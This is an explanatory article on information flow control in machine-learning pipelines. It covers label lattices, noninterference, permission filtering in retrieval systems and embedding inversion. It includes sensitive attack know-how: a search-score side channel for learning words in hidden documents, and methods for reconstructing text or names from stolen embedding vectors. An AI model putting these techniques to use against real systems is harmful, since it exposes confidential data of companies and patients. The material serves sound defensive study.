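# Tracking confidential data through machine-learning pipelines with information flow control

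## Labels, lattices and taint tracking

Information flow control is a branch of computer security concerned with what happens to data after a program reads it. Such a system attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label to everything a program computes from that data, and checks the label before releasing any output. Early work, in the 1970s, concerned classified files on computers shared by people with different clearances. The problem has returned with machine learning, where a company may let a language model search its documents, summarize them or train on them, and then serve the results to employees with different permissions. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, note that a single model often serves all users and that training discards the records of who may read what.

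### Why access control stops too early

Most systems protect confidential files by access control, which checks that a user or program has permission to open a file but does not control what happens to the data afterward. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that to keep data secret this way, its owner would have to grant access only to programs that never pass it on improperly, and access control cannot identify those programs. Myers and Liskov (1997) observe in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* that whoever trusts one program with data must also trust every other program the data might reach from there.

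Suppose a company has three documents. Alice and Bob may read document A, Alice and Carol may read document B, and document P is public. Access control allows an assistant program working for Alice to open all three. If the program then writes a comparison of A and B and posts it on a page that Bob reads, Bob learns information from B without opening it. A label on the comparison could prevent this if the system had a rule for determining that label.

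### Denning's lattice

Denning's model in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) has a set of labels (she calls them security classes), a relation that specifies when information may flow from one label to another, and an operation that combines the labels of several inputs into the label of the result. She defines information as flowing from one object to another whenever the first affects the value of the second, even if nothing is copied directly.

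A designer cannot choose these parts freely. If information may flow from a first label to a second and from the second to a third, it must also be allowed to flow from the first to the third, since a program could move the information in two steps anyway. The combining operation must give a result a label at least as restrictive as the label of every input. Otherwise, a program that may store a + b in some place but may not store a there could set b to zero and store the sum. The label need not be more restrictive than that, because if a place may receive a and b separately, the two could be combined there. The result should therefore get the least restrictive label that still respects all the inputs, which is called the join of the input labels. An ordering of labels in which any two have a join is a lattice.

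The smallest useful lattice has two labels, public and secret. A finer one labels data with the set of people permitted to read it. *Flowsh* (2026), a design for a command shell that AI agents can operate, uses this kind of lattice for confidentiality. A set of readers is more restrictive when it contains fewer people, and the join of two sets is their intersection. If Alice and Bob may read A, Alice and Carol may read B, and everyone may read P, anything computed from A and P may go to Alice and Bob, anything from B and P to Alice and Carol, and anything from A and B to Alice only.

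Some systems use labels that list the data's sources or categories instead of its permitted readers. In Denning's example of medical, financial and criminal records, a result drawn from a medical and a financial record carries both marks, so the join is a union. The two conventions agree because adding a source's mark removes the readers who may not see that source.

In Myers and Liskov's version, a program may write to an output channel only if everyone who can read the channel is among the permitted readers of the data. The comparison of A and B has the label {Alice} and the page has the readers {Alice, Bob}, so the system refuses to post it. It would allow a summary of A and P. Because the system checks readers when data is output, a program may safely compute on data that its own user has no right to see. This is useful for something like a search index, which has to handle every document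 in the company.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Information can reach an output in two ways, and Denning's names for them are still in use. In an explicit flow, the program passes the data along directly:

```
x = salary_in(A)
y = x + 100
send(y, Carol)
```

Carol can subtract 100 to recover the salary. A system that tracks labels prevents this leak. It gives x A's label and gives y the join of that label with the label of a public constant. The last line then fails because Carol is not in {Alice, Bob}.

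In an implicit flow, the data only decides which instructions run:

```
y = 0
if "merger" in A: y = 1
send(y, Carol)
```

The values 0 and 1 are constants that anyone may see, and neither comes from A. But Carol still learns whether A contains the word "merger", and with enough such questions she could reconstruct the document.

### Taint tracking and the branch that never ran

Dynamic taint tracking propagates labels while a program runs. The system marks data at chosen sources, copies the marks to the result of each instruction that uses marked data, and checks for marks where data leaves. TaintDroid, a research extension of the Android phone system from around 2010, did this for phone apps with marks for location, phone number and device identifiers. Its developers ran 30 popular apps and found 105 network connections carrying marked data, 37 of which they judged clearly legitimate. In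 the remaining connections, half of the apps sent the user's location to advertising servers. Tracking slowed a processor benchmark by about 14 percent, which made the method look practical. However, TaintDroid followed only explicit flows, and its developers acknowledged that a malicious app could therefore get data out through its control flow.

Part of the gap is easy to close. Denning describes a proposal by Fenton, who gave the current position in the program a label of its own, so that inside an if statement every assignment picks up the label of the condition. In the "merger" program, y then takes A's label whenever the word occurs. When the word does not occur, no assignment takes place, y stays public, and Carol receives a 0 from which she can infer that the word is absent. Fenton himself found a program that defeats the scheme whatever the secret is. Let a be a secret truth value:

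```
b = False; c = False
if not a: c = True
if not c: b = True
```

If a is true, the second line does nothing and c remains false and public. The third line tests this public value and sets b to true, with a public label. If a is false, the second line sets c to true and marks it secret. The test in the third line fails, so b remains false and public. In both cases b ends up equal to a but labeled public.

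The leak comes from an assignment that did not execute, so a tracker that monitors a single run has no record of it. A compiler can account for the leak because it analyzes both branches. Denning had the compiler insert an instruction at the end of the second line that raises the label of c whether or not the assignment executed. Sabelfeld and Myers make the general point that confidentiality is a property of all of a program's possible runs, so one run can never establish it.

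Language models make both data flow and control flow harder to track. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through a language model an open problem. When the input combines several sources, the only safe assumption at present is that the output derives from all of them, so only Alice may read an output based on A and B. Control flow around the model matters more than it did in phone apps, because what an AI agent reads can decide which tool it calls next. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of agent programs, analyzes the confidentiality guarantee of Fides, an earlier label-tracking design for agents. It finds that the guarantee is a taint-tracking one that leaves out such control flow, and is therefore weakest where data and control are interchangeable.

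### Label creep

The only safe way for a purely run-time system to handle implicit flows is to treat everything the program does after testing a secret as secret. Labels then only rise, which is known as label creep. Sabelfeld and Myers describe this as the reason run-time labelling proved too restrictive for general use, because the results of computation tend to end up with labels too sensitive for their purpose. If an assistant that keeps a memory reads B for Alice in the morning, it can send nothing to Bob in the afternoon, even if that afternoon's work concerns only A.

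Coarse marking causes the same problem even without implicit flows. TaintDroid's developers had to stop marking one of the phone's subscriber numbers because the marks spread to almost everything. The number contains a country code and a network code that Android uses throughout the system.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that a better arrangement of the system can reduce this loss but not prevent it. They simulated groups of agents that exchange data while they work through tasks of up to 20 tool calls. Some calls introduced a high-sensitivity label, and every agent kept the join of all the labels it had been exposed to. They measured loss as the share of tool calls that introduced the high label or ran under it. Arrangements with more direct connections had lower loss, because fewer agents picked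 up a label merely by relaying a message (the rank correlation between density of connections and loss was −0.96). With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, loss was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central hub than under direct communication. But labels spread even under direct communication. The simulation ran no language model and counted only labelled calls, so it doesn't show how many real tasks would have failed. The conclusion hardly depends on that, because no arrangement of agents can lower a label under a rule that only lets labels rise.

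### Declassification

Something has to lower labels, then, and declassification is the deliberate, authorized decision to do so. Myers and Liskov worked out who may take it when data has several sources. Their labels keep a separate entry for each owner, with the readers whom that owner accepts. Suppose Bob owns A and Carol owns B. The comparison of the two carries the label

{Bob: Alice, Bob; Carol: Alice, Carol}

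and its effective readers are those on every list, which again means Alice. An owner may add readers to the owner's own entry, or remove the entry altogether, and may not touch anyone else's. For Bob to read the comparison, Carol has to add him. Bob's own consent changes nothing, since his entry already includes him. Alice can read everything and can release nothing. To publish the comparison, both owners must agree. This is why the entries stay separate: a label with one merged list of readers would no longer show whose restriction excluded whom.

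In Myers and Liskov's example of a medical study, patients let a trusted program extract abridged records for a group of researchers, who compute statistics and publish them. Publication removes all restrictions from data derived from private records. Myers and Liskov consider this acceptable as long as there are so many patients that nobody can recover an individual's data from the result. Differential privacy later offered a numerical bound for this judgement.

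*Agent libOS* (2026) summarizes research on declassification as the study of what a system releases, who may release it, and where and when. In its own runtime system for AI agents, each release is valid for one use and only for one actor, one destination, one exact payload and particular versions of the source documents. An approval to send Bob today's comparison would not cover tomorrow's.

### Noninterference

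Label tracking marks too much when a program reads A but doesn't use it, and too little in Fenton's program. To judge the tracking, we need a definition of security that doesn't mention labels.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave one under the name of noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To make this exact, take any sequence w of commands from any users, and let p(w) be the same sequence with every command of the first group deleted. Write out(w, u) for what user u sees after w. Noninterference holds if, for every w and every user u in the second group,

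out(w, u) = out(p(w), u).

Sabelfeld and Myers give the form of noninterference that is more common for programs. If a program runs twice on inputs that differ only in their confidential part, an observer without clearance must see no difference. The "merger" program fails this test because Carol sees different numbers when it runs on a version of A with the word and a version without it.

Wutschitz and colleagues carried the definition over to machine learning. They describe a system as a function f(x, D, U), where x is a query, D the whole collection of documents and U the set of users who will see the answer. The function covers training as well as answering. Each document d has a label ℓ(d), its set of permitted readers, and D_U stands for the documents that all users in U may read:

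D_U = {d ∈ D : U ⊆ ℓ(d)}.

For the collection of A, B and P this gives:

| Users U | D_U |
|---|---|
| Alice | A, B, P |
| Bob | A, P |
| Carol | B, P |
| Alice and Bob | A, P |
| Bob and Carol | P |

A larger audience never has more documents in common, and the set for a combined group is the intersection of the sets for its parts. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every U, every query x, every pair of collections D and D′ and every set S of possible answers,

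D_U = D′_U implies Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S].

The definition uses probabilities because training and text generation both involve chance, so two runs may differ even on identical data. If B is deleted or replaced by any other text that Bob may not read, the probability of each possible answer to each of his questions must stay exactly the same. Bob then cannot learn anything about B however he words his questions, because the answers depend only on documents he could have opened himself. The comparison holds the query fixed, so if Alice pastes a paragraph of B into her question, the system must treat the question as a labelled input too, and the answer inherits its restrictions.

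### Counting leaked bits

Some useful programs cannot satisfy exact equality. Myers and Liskov discuss a password checker, which interferes because its yes-or-no reply has to depend on the stored password to be useful. They justify declassifying the reply by arguing that it reveals very little.

Quantitative information flow puts a number on "little". The information leaked is the uncertainty about the secret before the output is known minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. A lecture, Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), uses a secret number of 32 bits with all values equally likely. A program that outputs the last five bits leaves 27 bits unknown:

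32 − 27 = 5 bits leaked.

*Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) proves that the exact amount of information a program leaks is hard to compute in general, and notes that noninterference is the case where that amount is zero.

The usual formula for leakage averages over all outcomes, which can mislead. Suppose a second program outputs the whole number if it is divisible by eight and outputs 1 otherwise. By this formula it leaks about 4.2 bits, less than the first program. Yet in one run out of eight the observer learns the secret completely, whereas after the first program the chance of guessing it is one in 2^27, or about one in 134 million. A measure based on the chance of guessing the secret in a single try reverses the ranking, with 5 bits for the first program and about 29 for the second. The difference matters for any system that usually reveals nothing but occasionally reproduces a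 confidential passage in full.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that the label on a language model's output include an estimate of how much the output conveys about each labelled input, though this is still only a proposal.

### The path of a document through a machine-learning system

Confidential text changes form several times in such a system. Software first cuts each document into chunks, short passages that it can index separately. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it near other texts of similar meaning. When a user asks a question, the retrieval step finds the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A language model then takes the question and these chunks as input and generates an answer or a summary. Documents can also serve as training data for adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute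 every output. Distillation trains a second model (the student) to imitate the outputs of the first (the teacher).

A chunk of document A contains information from A alone, but a summary of documents A and B may mix information from both in one sentence. Training a model on A, B and P stores information from them in weights that can't be separated by source. A student model may then learn some of that information from the teacher model's answers without receiving any of the documents.

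## Splitting documents and retrieving the pieces

Before a system can search a company's documents, it has to extract the text of each file and cut it into chunks. Chunk size is a compromise, as Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, because a large chunk mixes several subjects and a small one breaks up the sense. A database stores each chunk's embedding with metadata, such as the name of the source file. Let φ be the embedding model. For a question q, the database returns the k chunks c with the highest values of

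sim(φ(q), φ(c)),

where sim measures how close two embeddings lie. In many systems a second model puts these chunks in a finer order before the language model receives their text. The embedding needs the same label as the chunk, since an attacker who obtains stored embeddings can often reconstruct text from them, as Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*.

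### The label of a chunk

A chunk cut from document A can take A's label, {Alice, Bob}, unchanged. Every later step in the pipeline is harder to label, but the label can still be lost during splitting in several ways.

Labels can first be lost during parsing. The file system or sharing service usually stores a file's list of permitted readers outside the file, so a parser that receives only the text produces chunks without labels. The safe default is to let nobody read an unlabeled chunk. If the default is "public", a parsing error that drops a confidential chunk's label makes that chunk readable by everyone.

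Some documents need more than one label. Suppose the first half of a report is for all staff and the second half, about planned layoffs, is for Alice only. A single label for the file either exposes the second half or hides the first. Labeling each paragraph solves this, but the software may still produce a chunk that crosses the boundary, because consecutive chunks often overlap so that sentences keep their context. That chunk's label must be the join, {Alice}, so the staff lose access to a few harmless sentences unless the software always cuts at the boundary.

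Late chunking and contextual chunking, two newer techniques that Mu and colleagues mention, make it harder to keep a separate label for each paragraph. Late chunking runs the embedding model over a long text and then divides the result. Contextual chunking adds a short description of the whole document to each chunk. With either technique, a chunk from the first half of the report may contain some information about the layoffs, so it needs the join of the labels of everything that went into it.

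Merged duplicates need a different rule. If the same paragraph appears in A and B, an index may store it once to save space. Bob may read only A, Carol only B, and Alice both. The join would admit only Alice, which is stricter than necessary because the paragraph doesn't combine information from the two documents. The merged record should keep both labels, admit anyone on either list, and show each reader only the sources they may open. Deleting the copy in A must also end Bob's access.

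### Filtering before and after the search

With labels in place, the database can discard forbidden chunks before it searches or after. Suppose Bob asks a question, k is 3, and the closest chunks are these:

| Chunk | Similarity to the question | May Bob read it? |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.91 | no |
| B2 | 0.88 | no |
| A1 | 0.80 | yes |
| P1 | 0.62 | yes |
| A2 | 0.55 | yes |

If the system searches before filtering, it finds B1, B2 and A1, discards B1 and B2, and gives Bob only A1. If it filters first, he gets A1, P1 and A2.

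The usual fix is to fetch αk candidates instead of k. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a study of how to keep suspect records out of search results, shows that the search still returns too few results exactly when the hidden share of the candidates exceeds 1 − 1/α. With k = 10 and α = 5, that means more than 40 of the 50 candidates. The average hidden share is a poor guide because failures come from the questions with the highest shares. Confidential documents tend to cluster by subject, so nearly all the candidates for a question about a secret project may be confidential.

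Extra candidates slow the search. In *HoneyBee*, Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) measured this on a million rows of Wikipedia text with 1,000 simulated users in 100 roles, holding accuracy at 95 percent of the correct results. In a workload modelled on a company hierarchy, the average user could read 3.6 percent of the documents. If forbidden chunks were spread evenly, a search for ten permitted chunks would need about 280 candidates. HoneyBee, which copies some chunks into several smaller indexes, answered six times faster than a single index with a filter afterward and used 1.4 times the storage. A separate index for every role used 3.5 times the storage. In another workload, users had up to nine roles each and could read 28.5 percent of the documents on average. An index for every combination of roles needed 408 times the storage, and the single filtered index was almost as fast as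 separate indexes for the roles.

*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) divides the collection more finely. It groups chunks that have exactly the same permitted roles, then copies or merges these groups within a storage budget. The method was 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than HoneyBee when each query came from a single role. Merging saves storage by creating "impure" indexes, which contain chunks that some of their users are not allowed to read. Searches of these indexes have to filter their results, so the method does not guarantee that forbidden chunks have no effect on the search.

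A system can also filter the language model's answer after it is written, but this has worked much less well in tests. In *Contextual Candour* (2026), a model received restricted text together with instructions about what to disclose, and leakage was 46.5 percent. When the same model checked its own answers in a second pass, leakage fell to 33.8 percent, and with a stronger model as the checker, it fell to 10.4 percent. In *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a filter against copied wording. It eliminated copied passages of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), but an attacker who adapted three questions to the previous answers still recovered 48.3 percent of the hidden facts, which could not have leaked this way if the forbidden chunks had never reached the model.

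The filter must also account for everyone who will read the answer. Databases with role-based permissions let a user read everything that any of the user's roles may read, which is a union. But if Alice asks a question in a chat that Bob also reads, the search must use the intersection of what they may each read, A and P. A filter that checks only the account that sent the question would include B.

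### What hidden documents still influence

In the example, Bob asked for three chunks and got one, so he can infer that two chunks he may not read are closer to his question than anything else he could have received. He can find out what the hidden documents are about by varying the question. This is an implicit flow like the one in the "merger" program, except that the number of results reveals the information instead of the 0 or 1.

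Keyword search has a better-studied leak, and it matters here because many systems now combine keyword and embedding search. A common scoring rule gives rare words more weight:

score = tf · (1 + ln(N / (df + 1)))

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, N is the number of documents in the index, and df is the number of those documents that contain the word. If the index covers everyone's documents, N and df are counted across all of them.

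Suppose Bob suspects that B contains the code name "Falcon". He adds two documents of his own, one consisting of that word and one consisting of a random string that nobody else would use. He then searches for each and subtracts the first score from the second:

difference = ln((df + 1) / 2)

If no other document contains "Falcon", df is 1 and the difference is 0. If B contains it too, df is 2 and the difference is about 0.41. In the second case, Bob has learned a word in B even though the filter worked perfectly and gave him only his own two documents.

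In *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes* (2017), Wang, Grubbs and colleagues turned this idea, which others had described in 2005, into a working attack on commercial services. GitHub had split its index into many parts, each with its own counts, so they first had to place a document of their own in each part, which took 104 hours and yielded 191 documents. They estimated that testing a million possible words on every part would then take about a day. Hiding the scores is probably not enough, because the order of the results depends on them. Wang and colleagues proposed taking word frequencies from public text instead, which removes the dependence on other people's files. Elastic still warns, on its *Security limitations* page for the Elasticsearch search engine, that users with restricted access can count the inaccessible documents that contain a given term.

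The similarity of two embeddings doesn't depend on such counts. But instead of comparing the question with every chunk, a large database usually links each embedding to its near neighbours in a graph and follows the links toward the question. Hidden embeddings are part of that graph, so they can affect which permitted chunks the search finds and how long it takes. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects for deleted records that remained in the graph. These records made results worse for live users, and searches ran 4.3 percent faster once the records were actually removed. A timing difference of that size reveals much less to an attacker than a word count does, but noninterference rules out even small effects.

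An index built only from chunks that the reader may see has neither problem. For small collections, the database can also skip the graph and compare the question with every permitted chunk, which Han and colleagues found faster than a graph search.

### Why restricted retrieval satisfies noninterference

Wutschitz and colleagues argue that a retrieval system can meet the definition of noninterference exactly. Let g be a language model with weights θ that receives the question x and whatever the search finds among the documents D_U, which everyone in the audience U may read. The whole system is then

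f(x, D, U) = g_θ(x, D_U).

If two collections D and D′ differ only in documents the audience may not read, then D_U = D′_U. In both cases the model receives the same question and searches the same documents with the same weights, so each possible answer has the same probability under D as under D′. This proof does not depend on how well the model withholds confidential information, because the model has no information that this audience may not see.

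The proof depends on correct labels. If a parser wrongly marks a chunk of B as readable by Bob, the chunk belongs to his D_U and the system will show it to him. Wutschitz and colleagues also assume that label changes take effect immediately.

The weights θ must come only from public data. If the company had trained the model on all its documents, the weights would depend on D, and B could influence Bob's answers without any retrieval. With weights trained on public data, even an attacker who can inspect the whole model learns nothing about the documents.

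The notation also requires everything between the question and the answer to use only D_U, including the embedding model, the model that reorders the results, the word counts and the index. This is easy to miss in practice. Elasticsearch's scores depend on all of D, so a system that passes them on does not have the form g_θ(x, D_U), even if it never returns a forbidden document.

### The 2023 experiment

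Wutschitz and colleagues also used GPT-3, a language model long since surpassed, to test how much useful information such a system retains. They used 39,708 journal articles from the publisher Elsevier and a second collection from the preprint server arXiv, and gave each author permission to read the articles they had written or co-written. The model had to predict the rest of an abstract from its beginning. In the retrieval runs, the system used the beginning as a query and placed up to 24 passages from permitted articles in front of it.

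The measure was perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the text that actually follows. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to the n tokens of a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. With the first 10 percent of an Elsevier abstract as the prompt, the results were:

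| Private text the model could use | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| All articles, through fine-tuning | 10.6 |
| Articles that all the abstract's authors may read, through retrieval | 8.60 |
| The same without the article being predicted | 9.71 |
| Articles by a random other author, through retrieval | 11.2 |

Retrieval from the authors' articles gave a figure of 7.78 when the prompt was a quarter of the abstract. Those articles include the one whose abstract the model is predicting, so the model is partly completing a summary of a text it can retrieve. Without that article, about half of the improvement disappears. The 9.71 is the better estimate for someone starting to write about a new subject, and the 11.2 shows that irrelevant passages do slight harm.

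The fine-tuning result is weak evidence against fine-tuning because the training service accepted only pairs of prompts and completions. Wutschitz and colleagues therefore had to train the model to predict the next sentence, and it did worse on the arXiv articles than GPT-3 without fine-tuning (13.9 against 12.6). A smaller comparison on 50 Elsevier abstracts is more informative. For each abstract, they trained a separate model on the articles that its authors could read. These models scored 8.50, and retrieval from the same articles scored 8.42. Both methods satisfy noninterference, but fine-tuning requires a new model for every set of readers.

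Newer work mostly treats the question as settled on practical grounds. Mu and colleagues attribute the success of retrieval to its low cost and its access to current data, but these advantages don't show which method predicts private text better. The gap in the table could be quite different with a different model and a better training method.

### When a permission changes

The system works out D_U afresh for each question, so a new label takes effect at the next one. Suppose Carol, who owns B, lets Bob read it and later changes her mind:

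| Time of Bob's question | Label of B | Documents searched for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Before | {Alice, Carol} | A, P |
| After Carol adds him | {Alice, Bob, Carol} | A, B, P |
| After Carol removes him | {Alice, Carol} | A, P |

Nobody has to retrain a model, whereas a model trained on B would keep what it had learned from it. But the table describes a filter that reads the current label. Many systems instead copy permissions into the chunks' metadata once, when they build the index. If they never refresh those copies, they will keep serving B to Bob after the last row. Refreshing the copies for a document of a thousand chunks takes a thousand updates.

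*Bounded Provisional Visibility* describes the resulting choice between checking search results against an authoritative list and filtering records inside the index. Checking after the search hides a record quickly but may leave too few results. Filtering inside the index returns a full set, but how soon it hides a record depends on how the database synchronizes its copies. A system can do both by searching with the index filter and then checking the few chunks it finds against the list. The final check enforces withdrawn permissions at once. Newly granted permissions must wait for the index to update, but that delay is safer than a delay in withdrawing access.

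Roles reduce the work of updating permissions. If a chunk's metadata names the roles that may read it and a separate list records who has each role, moving an employee to another department takes one new entry in that list and no change to any chunk. In HoneyBee, removing a user changes no index, and adding or removing a role requires updates only to the indexes that the role uses. In Zhong and colleagues' test, however, after about five roles had been added, searches became slower than after a complete rebuild. Han and colleagues note that in a single shared graph, removing a role's embeddings can break the links between those that remain and force a rebuild.

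Deleting a record requires more than changing permissions. Chakraborttii and colleagues deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a widely used database for embeddings. Searches no longer returned them, but all 500 embeddings were still in the index file, where anyone with access to the disk or an old backup could read them. Marking a record as deleted keeps Bob from retrieving it through the assistant, but doesn't protect it from an administrator who copies the file. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key on deletion, which works only if no copy of the key survives.

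Changes to the index also don't affect anything already retrieved from it. If Bob's assistant saved a summary of B while he had access, he can still read the summary unless it has its own label.

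## Embedding vectors

An embedding model is a program like any other, so the join rule gives a vector the label of its text, which is {Alice, Carol} for a chunk of document B. This can be inconvenient for companies that keep their text on their own servers and send only the vectors to an outside database service, whose staff are not allowed to read the documents. Giving the vectors a less restrictive label would be a declassification, and the usual justification is that nobody can read a text from a list of numbers.

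### Room for the text

A common size for an embedding is 1,536 numbers of 32 bits each:

1,536 × 32 = 49,152 bits.

A passage of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 needs far less:

32 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 500 bits.

The vector has about a hundred times the room needed for the text. By the same count, it could hold some 3,100 tokens, more than most chunks contain. Capacity therefore doesn't prevent the text from being recovered, but it doesn't prove that recovery is possible either. A model that gave every text the same vector would have just as much room and reveal nothing. Real models place texts of similar meaning close together, which might not preserve the exact wording, so only experiments can show whether the text can be recovered.

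### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Inversion means recovering a text from its embedding. Nobody can try all possible texts, so Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built a method that improves a guess step by step. Their attack, vec2text, requires the target vector e, a large collection of other texts with their embeddings from the same model φ, and the ability to embed new texts with φ. It looks for the text x with the highest value of

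cos(φ(x), e),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. A first model produces a guess from e. The attacker embeds the guess, and a second model receives the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between them and the wording of the guess. From these it produces a corrected text, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the target was a sentence about a German glass artist:

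| Round | Birth date and place in the guess | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974, Erlangen | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954, Egeland | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954, Ebingen | 0.99 |
| 4 | the same, with the original's comma | 1.00 |

The attacker can also stop guessing once the similarity is exactly 1. Different texts with the same vector seem to be very rare, so this value confirms the guess even if the attacker has never seen the original.

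Most of the method's success comes from comparing the embedding of each guess with the target embedding. After 50 rounds, a version that embedded its guesses recovered 52 percent of the texts exactly, while a version that corrected its guesses without embedding them recovered 4.2 percent.

### How much text comes back

In their best setting, Morris and colleagues recovered 92 percent of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly, using 50 rounds and considering several candidate texts at once. With a single candidate, they recovered 40.6 percent. Longer passages were much harder to recover. With an OpenAI embedding model of the time, they recovered 60.9 percent of passages of about 32 tokens and 8 percent of passages of about 81 tokens. Even partial recovery can expose confidential data. They exactly recovered only 26 percent of 32-token extracts from clinical notes, but they recovered 89 percent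 of the patients' full names. The names were invented, and other researchers had inserted them for such tests.

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with the original attack models and recovered 94 percent of texts in the best setting and 8.1 percent at 81 tokens. The model for 32-token OpenAI embeddings had never been released, and a model for texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8 percent of the short passages, compared with 60.9 percent in the original. An attacker can avoid this loss by training a model for the right length. Results on unfamiliar subjects were often worse than in the original. On biomedical text, BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for shared sequences of words, was 8.6 instead of 22.8, perhaps because of differences in model versions and sample sizes. The attack also recovered 36 percent of easy passwords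 and 4 percent of hard ones, even though passwords have little meaning for an embedding to capture.

Seputis and colleagues reused the released weights, so their study could not show how well a newly trained attack works. Elaasar and Lopes (*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, 2026) trained new attack models for two commercial embedding models and for GTR-base, the older open model used for the 92 percent result. Training the attack on each commercial model took about 60 hours on five graphics processors and used 8.8 million web passages. They then attacked 800 texts in each of five categories. Each text was 60 to 80 characters long, and the attack made at most five corrections, with one candidate at a time. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

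| Text | text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The health-related texts were chatbot requests containing words such as "symptom", and Elaasar and Lopes warn against applying the figure to patient records. Many such requests begin with stock phrases, which may make them easy to guess. The study had no comparison run without the target vector, so its results don't show how much of the recovered text the attack model would have guessed anyway. It also used one attack and one training run per model, and didn't count recovered names or numbers. The rates could well be higher with more rounds and more candidates.

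These texts are much shorter than a typical chunk. Chakraborttii and colleagues ran vec2text on the deleted vectors they found on disk, including vectors of Wikipedia passages up to 512 characters long. The recovered wording was mostly wrong, scoring about 21 out of 100 for matching words in the right order. But in 98 biographies of living people, the attack recovered 25.5 percent of the personal names and 46.4 percent of the places. Current evidence therefore suggests that vectors of ordinary-length chunks leak names and subjects more than they leak whole paragraphs.

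### Attackers with less access

Vec2text needs millions of training texts and unrestricted use of the embedding model. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) removes the first requirement. A small language model proposes continuations word by word, and the attacker embeds them with their own embedding model. The attacker sends the most promising ones to the target's embedding service and uses the returned vectors to fit a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's. The map helps rank the remaining candidates and improves with each round.

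Zero2Text used an average of 2,180 queries per text against an OpenAI model. On web passages it scored 38 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, while vec2text scored 11. The comparison limited vec2text to 1,000 training texts, so it shows what an attacker without training data can do, but not which method is stronger. Zero2Text usually recovered the gist and some names. It reconstructed a passage about BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation, as a different sentence that named the protocol and its use.

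Limiting queries to the embedding service would hinder both attacks, but *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes an attack that reconstructs text without embedding its guesses.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, considered an attacker who has stolen a database of vectors and doesn't know which model produced them. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate the vectors into the space of a model the attacker does have, without any text whose embedding is known in both spaces. It is trained to produce vectors indistinguishable from those of the attacker's model, to recover the original vectors when translating there and back, and to preserve the similarities among vectors. This works because different models arrange texts in similar patterns.

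For Wikipedia passages, the translated vector was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates in 82 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the pair of text models. For medical records, the range was 1 to 100 percent. The method needs many vectors from the unknown model. For one pair of models, accuracy was 92 percent with a million vectors, 81 percent with 50,000 and only 1 percent with 10,000, so a small index may be safe from it for now.

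Jha and colleagues then applied an inversion method to the translated vectors of 50 company emails. For the best pairs of models, a language model judged that the output revealed information about 80 percent of the emails. This is a lenient test. For example, an email about an expense report ready for approval became a garbled sentence about an upcoming expense statement. The attacker learned the subject, which may itself be confidential.

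Keeping the embedding model's name secret is weak protection. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) shows that an attacker can identify the model from unordered lists of the documents it retrieves, if the documents are public and the model is among known candidates. The attacker can use random strings of letters as queries, because different models retrieve different documents for them.

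### Defences and their cost

The simplest defence adds a random number to each number in the vector. Morris and colleagues tested it on GTR-base, whose vectors have 768 numbers and length 1. If the noise added to each number has standard deviation λ, the noise vector has length about λ√768. They measured search quality by NDCG@10, which is 1 when the first ten results are in the ideal order.

| λ | Length of noise relative to the vector | Search quality | BLEU of recovered text |
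|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

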